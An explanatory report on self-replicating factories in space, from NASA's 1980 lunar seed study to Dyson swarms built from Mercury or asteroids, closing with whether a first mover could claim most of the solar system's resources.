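NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, contains the best-known design for a seed. The design came from a 1980 summer study. Robots would unpack 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon and assemble a round factory 120 metres across. Some would melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor, and others would dig soil for chemical plants that extract metals and other materials. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

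After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components each working year. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. After 20 calendar years, there would be 512 factories if each one builds its own copy, or 12,367 if they all work together on each new factory, because equipment then starts producing sooner.

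The engineers assumed both the replication time of one working year and the mass of 100 tonnes, which was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. They then estimated what equipment such a factory would need. Their estimates for the separate systems add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. They called these numbers crude and meant the design as a proof of principle, so it is weak evidence about how fast a lunar factory could double.

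Their analysis of raw materials is more informative. To obtain enough of an element, the factory has to process this much soil per kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the engineers set at 0.93. Soil from the dark lunar plains is 41 per cent oxygen, 20 per cent silicon, 13 per cent iron and 7 per cent aluminium, but only 14 parts per million copper. A machine that is 1 per cent copper would require about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If aluminium replaced the copper, the wiring would require less than a kilogram of soil per kilogram of machine. The NASA design uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

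A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. The NASA factory, designed around 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms. To make 100 tonnes of product in a working year, the first would process 34 tonnes of soil an hour and the second about half a tonne. Either could reach 90 per cent closure with no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, so nearly all the digging is for the last 10 per cent. Assuming 93 per cent recovery of an element that makes up a few millionths of the soil is optimistic, so full closure would probably take even more soil.

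A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make every part it needs. If making each part requires m new kinds of part on average, the full list of parts is 1/(1 − m) times as long as the original one. It is 5 times as long if m is 0.8, and 20 times if m is 0.95. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. The list is finite for industry on Earth as a whole. However, NASA's engineers did not know how small a complete set of machines could be, and nobody has built one since.

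### Starting with cruder machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, first published in 2013) describes a way to avoid landing 100 tonnes of equipment. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. It makes a second generation from poor alloys, so the new equipment has to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Later generations improve until the sixth can make everything, including computer chips.

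Earth provides the designs, the remote operators and the missing electronics. The lunar colony makes 90 per cent of its electronics in the third generation, then 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent. Electronics account for about 5 per cent of the first set's mass, so a colony that imported only electronics would have roughly 95 per cent closure, as in the example above. Metzger and colleagues found that chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades if the colony never made its own.

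In their model, generations are two years apart. If the colony grows at full speed, 41 tonnes landed in stages grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment with up to 100,000 robots. If it holds back production until it is nearly independent, only 12 tonnes need to be landed, but it ends up with only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

These results depend heavily on manufacturing speed. Metzger and colleagues assumed that each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each printer must also make its own replacement. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time needs about six months to make its own mass, or 15 months if the copy is 2.5 times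 as heavy. The paper gives half these times, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Metzger and colleagues expected to reach a kilogram an hour by printing moulds and casting most parts in them.

Location matters almost as much. Near the lunar poles, some high ground is in sunlight most of the time, and solar panels there could power the factory for 70 per cent of each month. Nearer the equator, they could power it for only 40 per cent of the month, which would make the final industry less than a tenth as large.

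### Lighter seeds

Some designs need less equipment because they accept lower closure. Freitas and Merkle describe workshops held between 1978 and 1980 that estimated a mass of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that copy only part of themselves, with a doubling time of 90 days. Higher closure requires more kinds of manufacturing processes, which make the plant heavier, according to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016). The lightest and fastest designs therefore tend to need the most from Earth.

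*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) presents a design for a 70-kilogram spacecraft that mines asteroids and copies 70 per cent of its own mass. It prints structures and mechanical parts, but the chips, sensors and solar cells come from Earth, and each copy needs 23 kilograms of these imported parts. An ordinary probe, without the mining and printing equipment, would weigh 25 kilograms, so each copy saves only 2 kilograms of launch mass. At that rate, it would take more than 20 copies to save as much mass as the extra equipment adds, though Borgue and Hein put the break-even point at roughly a dozen probes. Such a spacecraft could reduce the cost of a large survey, but it could not start an economy, because copying ends when the imported parts run out.

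Another approach is to use only primitive tools. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a seed of about eight tonnes that turns an asteroid into the frame of a space station without further deliveries. The seed's robots can't make some of the original equipment, such as the lenses that focus sunlight, so the seed has full closure for building the frame but not for copying itself.

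Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, asked what an alien self-replicating probe would need if it came to the Solar System. He concluded that the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base and that the probe could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modelled on Britain's old Magnox reactors. Reactors would keep a factory running through the lunar night. But by the NASA soil figures, one tonne of uranium would require about 1.3 million tonnes of average lunar soil, so building reactors would be practical only with much richer deposits or after the industry had grown large.

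| Design | Seed | Closure | Replication time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops of 1978–80, from Freitas and Merkle | 15–107 t | Partial | 90 days | Regular supplies from Earth |
| NASA summer study | 100 t | Full closure as the goal | 1 working year (2 calendar years) | Replication time chosen in advance |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 t at first, 12–41 t in total | Rises to 100% | 2 years per generation | Faster printers; remote operators; local chips by the end |
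| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg | 70% | – | Earth supplies chips and solar cells for each copy |
| *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* | About 8 t | Full for the station frame only | – | Primitive tools; no deliveries |

### Working on the Moon

Lunar factories may also be best sited near the poles because ice there contains the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen needed to make plastics, rubber and many industrial chemicals. A tonne of ordinary lunar soil contains only about 100 grams each of carbon and nitrogen and 55 grams of hydrogen. Metzger and colleagues warn that this ice is limited and want industry to move to the asteroid belt as soon as it can.

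The vacuum is useful for some processes, such as coating surfaces with thin films of metal to make solar cells. It also makes ordinary lubricants evaporate and leaves no air to carry heat away. Almost all waste heat has to leave as radiation, at a rate of

P = εσAT⁴

where A is the radiator's area, T its absolute temperature, ε how well its surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good one) and σ a physical constant. At room temperature, each square metre gives off about 410 watts. The 1.7-megawatt NASA factory would need about 4,100 square metres of radiator, more than a third of its floor area. Doubling the absolute temperature multiplies the heat loss by 16, so furnaces are easy to cool and computers are not.

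Night is a bigger problem away from the poles. The same factory would have to store about 600 megawatt-hours to run through two weeks of darkness. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries would weigh 3,000 tonnes, 30 times as much as the seed. Shutting down at night would require less storage but would double the calendar time for each copy.

Lunar dust is fine and sharp, and it wears down seals and covers solar panels and radiators. Radiation damages electronics, which is why the NASA engineers planned to bury part of the factory's computer. Machines therefore wear out sooner, and spare parts are not available nearby. In one of Turyshev's calculations, with 3,000 tonnes of new equipment arriving each year, replacing worn-out equipment extends the construction of a settlement from 9 years to about 13. With 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches its planned size, because replacements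 eventually take up all the deliveries.

Structural parts are the easiest to make locally. Engineers can turn barely processed soil into building components with microwave heating or a printed binder, according to *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026). These components could be used for walls, landing pads and radiation shields. Making them locally would raise closure by mass quickly but do little to supply motors, bearings and chips.

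### What cheap AI labour would change

People can operate robots on the Moon from Earth despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. Metzger and colleagues suggest that operators should work in a simulation, while the robots copy their movements and correct for small differences from the simulation. Remote operation becomes expensive as the colony grows, because a company would need more than 400,000 full-time staff to operate 100,000 robots around the clock. It would not work in the asteroid belt, where the round-trip delay can exceed half an hour.

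In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), people operate the lunar factory from Earth, but factories on Mars or in the asteroid belt need astronauts on site. The number of astronauts grows with the factory, so skilled workers are effectively another import, and they need air and food. AI that could do the same work would eliminate this import. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) notes that a machine industry also needs no Earth-like habitat, but predicts that it will depend on Earth for precision parts at first.

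Data centres on Earth could do much of the computing for robots on the Moon, with simple chips in the robots handling quick reactions. Farther away, all the computing has to be local. One server can run about 30 workers at a time by Binder's figures, so 100,000 robots would need about 3,300 servers. At roughly 130 kilograms each, these would weigh 430 tonnes, about 1 per cent of the equipment in Metzger and colleagues' largest case. Local AI would therefore add little mass, but it would increase the demand for chips, which are the hardest part to make in space.

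Better robots would also reduce the cargo. When Metzger and colleagues assumed robots three times as productive as in their standard case, the total landed mass fell to about 12 tonnes. With robots a third as productive as the standard ones, it rose to 83 tonnes, because the colony had to import more robots before it could make its own.

AI might help most with design. Borgue and Hein kept their probe small partly because the AI of 2020 could not manage a large factory. Full closure requires redesigning thousands of parts around a few common elements, then checking that the factory can make each one fast enough. This is mostly engineering work, and very capable AI could do much of it before launch.

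Even with cheap labour, lunar industry would have to cope with soil that contains very little copper, long nights and the large mass of a chip plant. Engineers would also have to test new equipment in real dust and low gravity. If a part failed unexpectedly, a replacement from Earth would take days to reach the Moon and months or years to reach the asteroids. Turyshev considers pilot plants that process local materials a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years and expects broad industrial independence to take several decades more. Those estimates do not assume a robotic economy on Earth, which could shorten the timeline considerably by supplying much more equipment and engineering.

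### Launch costs and capacity

Metzger and colleagues used a launch price of about $10,000 a kilogram to low Earth orbit. They estimated that four kilograms must reach orbit for every kilogram landed near the lunar poles, so launching a 100-tonne seed would cost $4 billion, not counting the landers or the equipment itself. A study in PNAS Nexus projects prices of about $1,600 a kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040. At the same four-to-one ratio, launching the 2,560 tonnes of imports in year ten of the earlier example would cost about $16 billion at the 2030 price and $3 billion at the 2040 price. A large company could afford either, so the number of rockets may limit imports before the launch price does.

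Those forecasts rely on reusable rockets. SpaceX's Starship, the largest such project, first reached orbit in September 2026, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 communications satellites. Universe Today's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* reported that two engines shut down early and that SpaceX cut the mission short.

On 13 November Starship reached orbit again and released another 26 satellites. The first stage failed to return to the launch site and exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, according to UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*. Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026) reported that the launch tower caught the upper stage the next day, after more than 22 hours. SpaceX had reused first stages before, but none of the newest version. Neither orbital flight went beyond low Earth orbit.

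Forecasts of how often Starship will fly differ widely. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said after the September flight that Starship was "2 to 3 years away from hourly flights". Analysts at MoffettNathanson expect 50 to 60 flights a year later this decade, mostly for SpaceX's own satellites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Logs Thirteenth Starship Launch, First Starlink V3 Test* (2026).

If 60 flights a year each carried 100 tonnes to orbit, and all of it went towards lunar deliveries, about 1,500 tonnes a year would reach the Moon. That would cover the imports of the plant with 95 per cent closure until its ninth year. Hourly flights, 146 times as many, would deliver about 219,000 tonnes a year and cover the plant's imports for seven more years, until its sixteenth.

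A robotic economy on Earth could also build more rockets. If its launch capacity doubled every year, deliveries could keep up with a lunar plant that doubled just as fast, and 95 per cent closure would be enough until launches reached some limit on Earth. Greater launch capacity would also make a very early seed less useful. A 100-tonne plant that doubles every two years reaches 3,200 tonnes after a decade. Sixty Starship flights a year could deliver that much in little more than two years, so the early seed's main use would be for learning what works.

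### Plans for the Moon and for computing in orbit

SpaceX has announced plans for the Moon that resemble the first stage of these designs. In February 2026 Musk wrote that the company had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" there, which it could potentially build in less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. Entrepreneur's *SpaceX Wants to Build a City on the Moon in 10 Years* (2026) also cites a report that SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* reports that Musk told investors about those plans in August. NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon in early 2028.

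Actual production in space has been far more modest. Astronauts have had a plastic 3D printer on the International Space Station since 2016, and a NASA instrument on Mars produced 122 grams of oxygen from the air there between 2021 and 2023. Nobody has made a machine part from lunar soil on the Moon.

The 1980 summer study proposed four demonstrations on Earth before any launch. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then also build other useful products. Next it would make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally from raw soil. According to Borgue and Hein, the self-copying machines that existed in 2020 all used prefabricated parts, so they had reached only the first stage.

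Data centres in orbit may come sooner, because they need no local materials. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. In a suitable orbit, solar panels receive almost constant sunlight. A room-temperature radiator that gives off heat from both sides would need an area of about 1,200 square metres for each megawatt of computing. That is roughly a third of the area of the solar panels needed to supply the megawatt, so cooling adds weight but does not rule out orbital data centres.

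An orbital data centre built on Earth has zero closure, meaning it makes none of its own parts, so doubling the computing power in orbit requires launching as much hardware again. It could still pay for more rockets and give companies a reason to make the heavy, simple parts, such as panel frames and radiators, from lunar material.

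## Growth from a first factory to a swarm of solar collectors

If an industry on the Moon or the asteroids could make its own solar collectors, it could keep adding them in orbit around the Sun until they caught much of the Sun's light, far more than reaches Earth. Engineers call such an array a Dyson swarm, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea in 1960. The usual design has separate collectors or mirrors, each on its own orbit, because a solid shell around the Sun would be mechanically impossible (*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, 2026).

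The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. People use about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times as much, so matching it would take about 44 doublings of energy use. That would take 1,800 years if energy use kept growing by 1.7 per cent a year, as it did in 2025. It would take 44 years if energy use doubled every year, and less than four years if it doubled every month. At most six to eight of these doublings could realistically happen on Earth.

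Current plans are tiny by comparison. Musk has said that SpaceX aims to add 1 terawatt of solar power a year from Earth and later more than 1,000 terawatts a year from the Moon, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk en est persuadé*. A thousand terawatts is about 50 times all human energy use, but if SpaceX added that much every year, it would still need nearly four billion years to reach 1 per cent of the Sun's output. Only an industry that kept doubling could build a swarm in a useful time.

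### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who wanted a power source for launching probes to other galaxies. Machines would mine Mercury, launch the material into space and turn it into collectors. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury to launch more material. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

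- the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as useful energy;
- a tenth of that energy lifts material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into refining or is lost;
- turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years;
- half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors.

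Half of Mercury's mass, spread evenly over a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

They calculate that mining the whole planet takes 31 years and 85 days. The last material needs another five years of processing, so the swarm is complete after about 36 years. The collecting area doubles 55 times in that period, on average once every eight months.

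Armstrong and Sandberg wrote only that most of the material moves in the last four years. People who cite the plan sometimes put the share at 99 per cent, which is close to what the plan's assumptions imply. With a doubling time of eight months, the amount mined doubles six times in four years, so less than 2 per cent of the planet has been mined when those years begin.

### Why the collectors have to power the mining

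Pulling all of Mercury's material apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. With the planet's radius and the strength of sunlight there from EclipseWise's *Mercury Fact Sheet*, the sunlight striking Mercury comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Even if every watt went into lifting, the job would take

1.8 × 10^30 / 1.7 × 10^17 ≈ 10^13 seconds

or more than 300,000 years. With the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, it would take about 10 million. The Sun as a whole emits the same energy in 80 minutes, so the project is feasible only if the first collectors in space supply the power for the next ones.

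An early objection was that the swarm would take 174 years to generate as much energy as dismantling Mercury would use. The Forbes writer Alex Knapp calculated this with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, according to Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*. The figure implies that the collectors deliver only about a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete swarm with Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency would generate that much energy within two days, even counting what refining uses or wastes.

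### How much depends on the five-year delay

Processing material into collectors takes five years, which is nearly all of the construction time. One square kilometre of collectors near Mercury catches about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of that power reaches the planet, and a tenth of what arrives goes into lifting material, so each square kilometre launches about a million tonnes a year. That is enough for 136 square kilometres of new collectors. If the launched material became working collectors immediately, the swarm would double every two days.

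The earlier equation for construction delays, g = a × e^(−gL), shows the effect of waiting. Here a is 136 and L is the delay in years:

| Delay between mining and power | Doubling time | Time to complete the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 73 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 41 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 11 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | Under 2 years |

With a five-year delay, the equation gives a slightly longer time than Armstrong and Sandberg's 36 years, probably in part because it ignores how Mercury's gravity weakens as the planet shrinks.

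Five years seems long for robots that work around the clock, so the plan looks cautious in this respect. But both calculations cover only the energy for launching, and assume there are always enough mining machines, launchers and orbital factories to use it. In the last row of the table, all of that equipment would also have to double every 12 days. Binder thinks even a specially designed power supply could not copy itself much faster than that.

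### Counting doublings by mass

Another way to estimate the time is to count how many times the equipment would have to double. A space industry that starts with a million tonnes of equipment, or 10^9 kilograms, has to double 48 times to match Mercury's mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms.

| Starting point | Goal | Doublings | At one month each | At one year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | The Sun's whole output | 44 | 3.7 years | 44 years |
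| 1 km² of collectors | A full swarm at Mercury's distance | 55 | 4.6 years | 55 years |
| A million tonnes of equipment | The mass of Mercury | 48 | 4 years | 48 years |
| A 100-tonne lunar seed | The mass of Mercury | 62 | 5.1 years | 62 years |

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* gives a similar number of doublings, about 50, between the first factory and an industry producing 3 × 10^24 watts of electricity, roughly 1 per cent of the Sun's output.

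The size of the first factory has little effect on how long the swarm takes to build, because the equipment grows by doubling. Starting with 10,000 times as much equipment saves only 13 doublings. The swarm's final size matters little too. A swarm that is 0.1 per cent complete is only ten doublings from completion, and it already captures 20 billion times as much energy as people use today.

These counts are lower limits on the construction time because they assume that growth does not slow as the industry gets larger, although several things would probably slow it.

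### Mercury would overheat

Most of the energy beamed to Mercury would turn into heat, which the planet can lose only by radiation. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculated that Mercury would reach about 97,000 kelvin if it received all the Sun's power. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

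If machines on the surface can work only below a certain temperature, they can use only a fixed amount of power, and mining stops accelerating. The times in the next table assume, as thequantummilkman did, that each joule used for lifting produces another joule of heat:

| Surface temperature | Heat that Mercury can radiate | Time to lift the whole planet | Time to lift a thousandth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
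| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 W | 13,000 years | 22 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 W | 840 years | 1.4 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 W | 170 years | 3 months |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 W | 52 years | 1 month |

Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions would make these times up to nine times longer, because only a tenth of the energy they assume goes into lifting material. Refining the material in orbit would avoid much of the extra heat. Even so, nobody knows how to run a mine at 1,000 kelvin (over 700°C), so 31 years is not a credible time for dismantling the whole planet this way.

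Mercury's interior could store the heat only briefly. At the Sun's full power output, the entire planet would warm by more than one degree a second, and rock conducts heat so slowly that the surface would melt first. thequantummilkman proposes a more promising idea, which is to throw material a few hundred metres up for a passing satellite to catch and carry away. Most of the waste heat would then be in the satellite. But the satellite would have to survive a collision at orbital speed, and he did not work out how large it would need to be.

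### Thinner collectors

A swarm may not need a whole planet, so the table includes a thousandth of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg thought the most likely collector was a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiff struts. If made of iron, this film would weigh 8 grams per square metre, and a complete sphere of it at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have about a thousandth of the planet's mass, not counting the struts and the equipment that turns light into power.

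A solar collector must have a mass of at least about 0.8 grams per square metre, or the pressure of sunlight will exceed the Sun's gravity and push it away. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the minimum mass of a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun at about 2 × 10^20 kilograms, less than a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt.

In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called dismantling a planet the conservative assumption and relying on super-materials the daring one. That makes sense for strength, since half a millimetre of iron is more than thick enough for a collector. For heat and launching, however, dismantling a planet is the more daring assumption, because heavy collectors multiply the mass that has to be launched.

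Launching is a problem even without the heat. Electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers, which would throw material off the surface without rockets, exist only as prototypes. According to David's *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*, their developers believed a lunar version several kilometres long could launch 600,000 tons a year. In the last four years of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, Mercury would need over 100 trillion such launchers, more than one for every square metre of its surface. The ground would also sink an average of more than 1.5 kilometres a day. Thin collectors would reduce the number of launchers a thousandfold, but each launcher would still have to launch far more than the lunar design for them all to fit on the planet.

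### Reaching the right orbits

Collectors that all orbited in the same plane as Mercury would catch only a narrow band of sunlight. To intercept light in every direction, a swarm needs orbits at every tilt, as *Dust to Dust* (2026) points out. Tilting a circular orbit by an angle θ requires a change in velocity of

Δv = 2v × sin(θ/2)

where v is the orbital speed. Mercury travels at nearly 50 kilometres a second, according to NASA's *Mercury lithograph* (2009), so tilting a collector's orbit by 60 degrees requires a change of the same size. Giving a kilogram that much speed takes more than 1,000 megajoules, over 100 times the energy needed to lift it off Mercury. An ion engine with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres a second would use about four kilograms of propellant per kilogram of collector, so most of the mass leaving Mercury would have to be propellant.

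Pressure from sunlight could replace the propellant if the collectors were light enough. By a rough calculation for a perfect mirror, a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick could tilt its orbit by 60 degrees in less than a year by reflecting light to one side. A half-millimetre sheet is 500 times as heavy and would take about 400 years, far longer than the plan's five years.

The collectors must then avoid hitting one another. *Ground to Dust* (2025) estimates that a full swarm on random, unguided orbits would destroy itself in about one orbit, or 88 days at Mercury's distance, as fragments from each collision hit other collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg expected careful choice of orbits and small corrections to prevent this. That seems possible, but every collector would need working controls for as long as the swarm existed, and some would fail.

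### Scarce elements

Much of Mercury's iron is far below the surface. Its soil contains only 0.6 to 1.7 per cent iron, according to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, compared with 8 to 17 per cent magnesium and 5 to 10 per cent aluminium. The first collectors would therefore need to be made mainly of these lighter metals, which also make good mirrors. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that early collectors might contain less iron.

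Solar cells need more material than mirrors. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that a partial sphere of silicon cells, a little more than twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, could produce 4 per cent of the Sun's power but would take 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, about 40 per cent of Mercury's mass. Mirrors that focus light on a smaller number of cells or heat engines would need much less silicon.

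Peters chose such a distant orbit partly to protect Earth. He calculated that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would warm by up to 3°C. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block Earth's sunlight, so its builders would have to leave gaps or stop well short of completion.

Electronics may run short before metals do. A square kilometre of thin film weighs about 8 tonnes. If each one carried one kilogram of electronics for steering and communication, the full swarm would need about 40 trillion tonnes of electronics. Only an industry that made chips in space could supply that much.

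### Asteroids instead of Mercury

Mining asteroids would avoid the heat problem, because thousands of separate bodies have far more surface for their mass than one planet does. Their gravity is also very weak, so lifting a kilogram off an asteroid with a hundredth of Mercury's radius and the same density takes a ten-thousandth of the energy it takes on Mercury. Some asteroids contain metallic nickel-iron, which needs no smelting.

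The asteroid belt's main disadvantage is its small mass of 2 to 3 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1 per cent of Mercury's. If half of it were usable, it could supply a full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun with collectors weighing about 30 grams per square metre. That is enough for thin films but not for half-millimetre sheets.

The belt is also much farther from the Sun. Sunlight in the middle of it is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, so a first factory there would need about 50 times the collecting area for the same power. Sending finished collectors inward to Mercury's orbit would take about a year on the simple route that uses the least fuel, and would require velocity changes of about 24 kilometres a second, compared with 4.3 to escape from Mercury. Leaving the collectors in the belt would avoid the trip, but a full swarm would then need about 50 times the area.

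Mercury is therefore the better place to start if a project can get equipment there, but asteroids become more attractive once heat limits mining there. The same blogger suggested starting with Mercury and then switching to asteroids. If collectors can be very thin, either source has enough material, and a builder could choose whichever was easier to mine.

An informal estimate is that a swarm made mostly from asteroids would take 20 to 60 years to build. It is based on an unpublished model that adds refining costs and tests different construction times, and its author calls the range a subjective opinion. The range is plausible for doubling times of about five months to a year, but without the model, readers cannot check how it handles transport or scarce materials.

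### Technology that does not exist

All these estimates assume that the machines already work. Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-copying machines and the necessary AI to become available "over the next few millennia", so their 31-year estimate does not include the time needed to invent them. They described their work as exploratory engineering, the study of designs that obey known physics but that nobody can build yet. They also warned that judging when or whether anyone could build such a machine is much harder than showing that physics allows it.

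Sceptics can question nearly every step. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw materials, landed mining equipment on Mercury or beamed useful amounts of power between planets. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov thought it possible that fully self-replicating factories would come only after people had colonised the Solar System. His design relies on human operators and imported parts, so it could not grow into a swarm at the speeds considered here unless AI replaced the operators and the factory could make every part itself.

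Estimates based on more familiar technology predict much slower growth. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) proposed satellites around Mars that could, within 50 years of the start of construction, supply as much power as people used in 2019. The swarm would then only be at the starting point for the 44 doublings.

Very capable AI might develop the missing technology quickly, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate how quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI think such estimates are worth attempting because exploratory engineering has sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. The researchers admit that they picked successful examples. A rocket is also a single machine, whereas a swarm needs mines, refineries, chip plants and launchers that work on another world and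 can all copy themselves. AI designers would still have to test each of them there.

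## Whether the first actor in space could take most of the solar system

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and nobody owns the rest. In the Forethought note on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson treated this as a separate route to dominance, one that does not depend on larger economies growing faster. A country with a temporary lead could take resources that no one has claimed yet. The high seas are one example, but space has far more to take. The argument runs as follows:

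1. Nearly all the energy and raw material in the solar system is unclaimed.
2. Whoever first builds a self-expanding industry there will occupy more of it than anyone else.
3. The owners of that industry can keep what they occupy.
4. A temporary lead in technology or output therefore becomes a permanent lead in resources.

Davidson concluded that if countries take resources in proportion to the size of their economies, a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the solar system. Its share would not rise, but its lead would become permanent, even if rivals later matched its technology. If the race is winner-takes-all, the same country might get more than 90 per cent, and expansion into space would itself make it dominant.

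He left open which of these would happen. Other countries might resist a leader that tried to take everything, since they would expect it to dominate them afterwards. But the leader might persuade them that it would respect their independence, or its advantage from being first might be too large for them to overcome.

Ordinary exponential growth favours the proportional outcome, since countries that start at the same time and double equally fast each keep the share they had of the initial investment. To take much more than its proportional share, a country would have to start well before the others, grow faster or keep them out.

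### How early a first mover would have to start

One informal argument for a winner-takes-all race compares two Dyson swarms that start at different times. When the first is almost complete, after about 36 years, it produces five times as much energy as the second. If both double every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, a fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so the first must have started about 19 months earlier. A one-year lead would produce a 2.8-fold gap.

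This comparison ignores the fact that both swarms need the same sunlight. They have to stop growing when they catch all of it between them, and a fivefold gap at that point leaves the leader with 83 per cent. The head-start formula also gives the lead that a first mover would need for other shares, if both sides begin with the same amount of equipment:

| Leader's share of the Sun's energy | Doubling every year | Every 8 months | Every month |
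|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 years | 13 months | 7 weeks |
| 90% | 3.2 years | 2.1 years | 3.2 months |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 months |
| 99.9% | 10 years | 6.6 years | 10 months |

The first actor in space would need a lead of several years to take nearly all of the solar system, unless its equipment can copy itself within weeks. If the equipment doubles every month, a rival one year behind might find the leader's robots already on the Moon and many of the asteroids, and could then take those sites only by force.

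Catching up also becomes expensive. In the same informal argument, the first mover's collecting area grows 80-fold in four years. If the first mover initially invested $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every 7.6 months. Steady growth at that rate would reach about 240-fold after five years, but the argument gives 150-fold, so the two figures do not fit a constant growth rate.

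At one doubling every 7.6 months, catching up would cost about $40 billion after four years, $360 billion after six, $3.2 trillion after eight and $29 trillion after ten. A rich country could easily afford $40 billion, but it could afford $3.2 trillion only with great difficulty. The rival's economy would also be growing, which would make the cost easier to bear. If industry on Earth doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large after four years, so spending 80 times the original investment would be only five times as heavy a burden.

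A first mover could overtake everyone on Earth with a small fraction of a complete swarm. After eight doublings of energy use, about the most the planet could realistically take, industry on Earth would use roughly 5,000 terawatts. Near Mercury, about 540,000 square kilometres of collectors, roughly the area of France, would catch that much sunlight. Starting from one square kilometre, the leader would need 19 doublings to build them, or about 13 years at eight months each. The swarm could then double another 36 times, which a rival that stayed on Earth could not match.

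### Whether rivals would notice, and whether they would wait

A lead of several years would be easier to get if nobody noticed the first collectors. Their builder could pose as an asteroid-mining company, which would need solar panels anyway. Thin collectors are almost invisible edge-on, and the Sun's glare would hide any behind it from telescopes on Earth. The person who suggested this gave only about a 20 per cent chance that anyone could keep the collectors hidden, and even then not for long.

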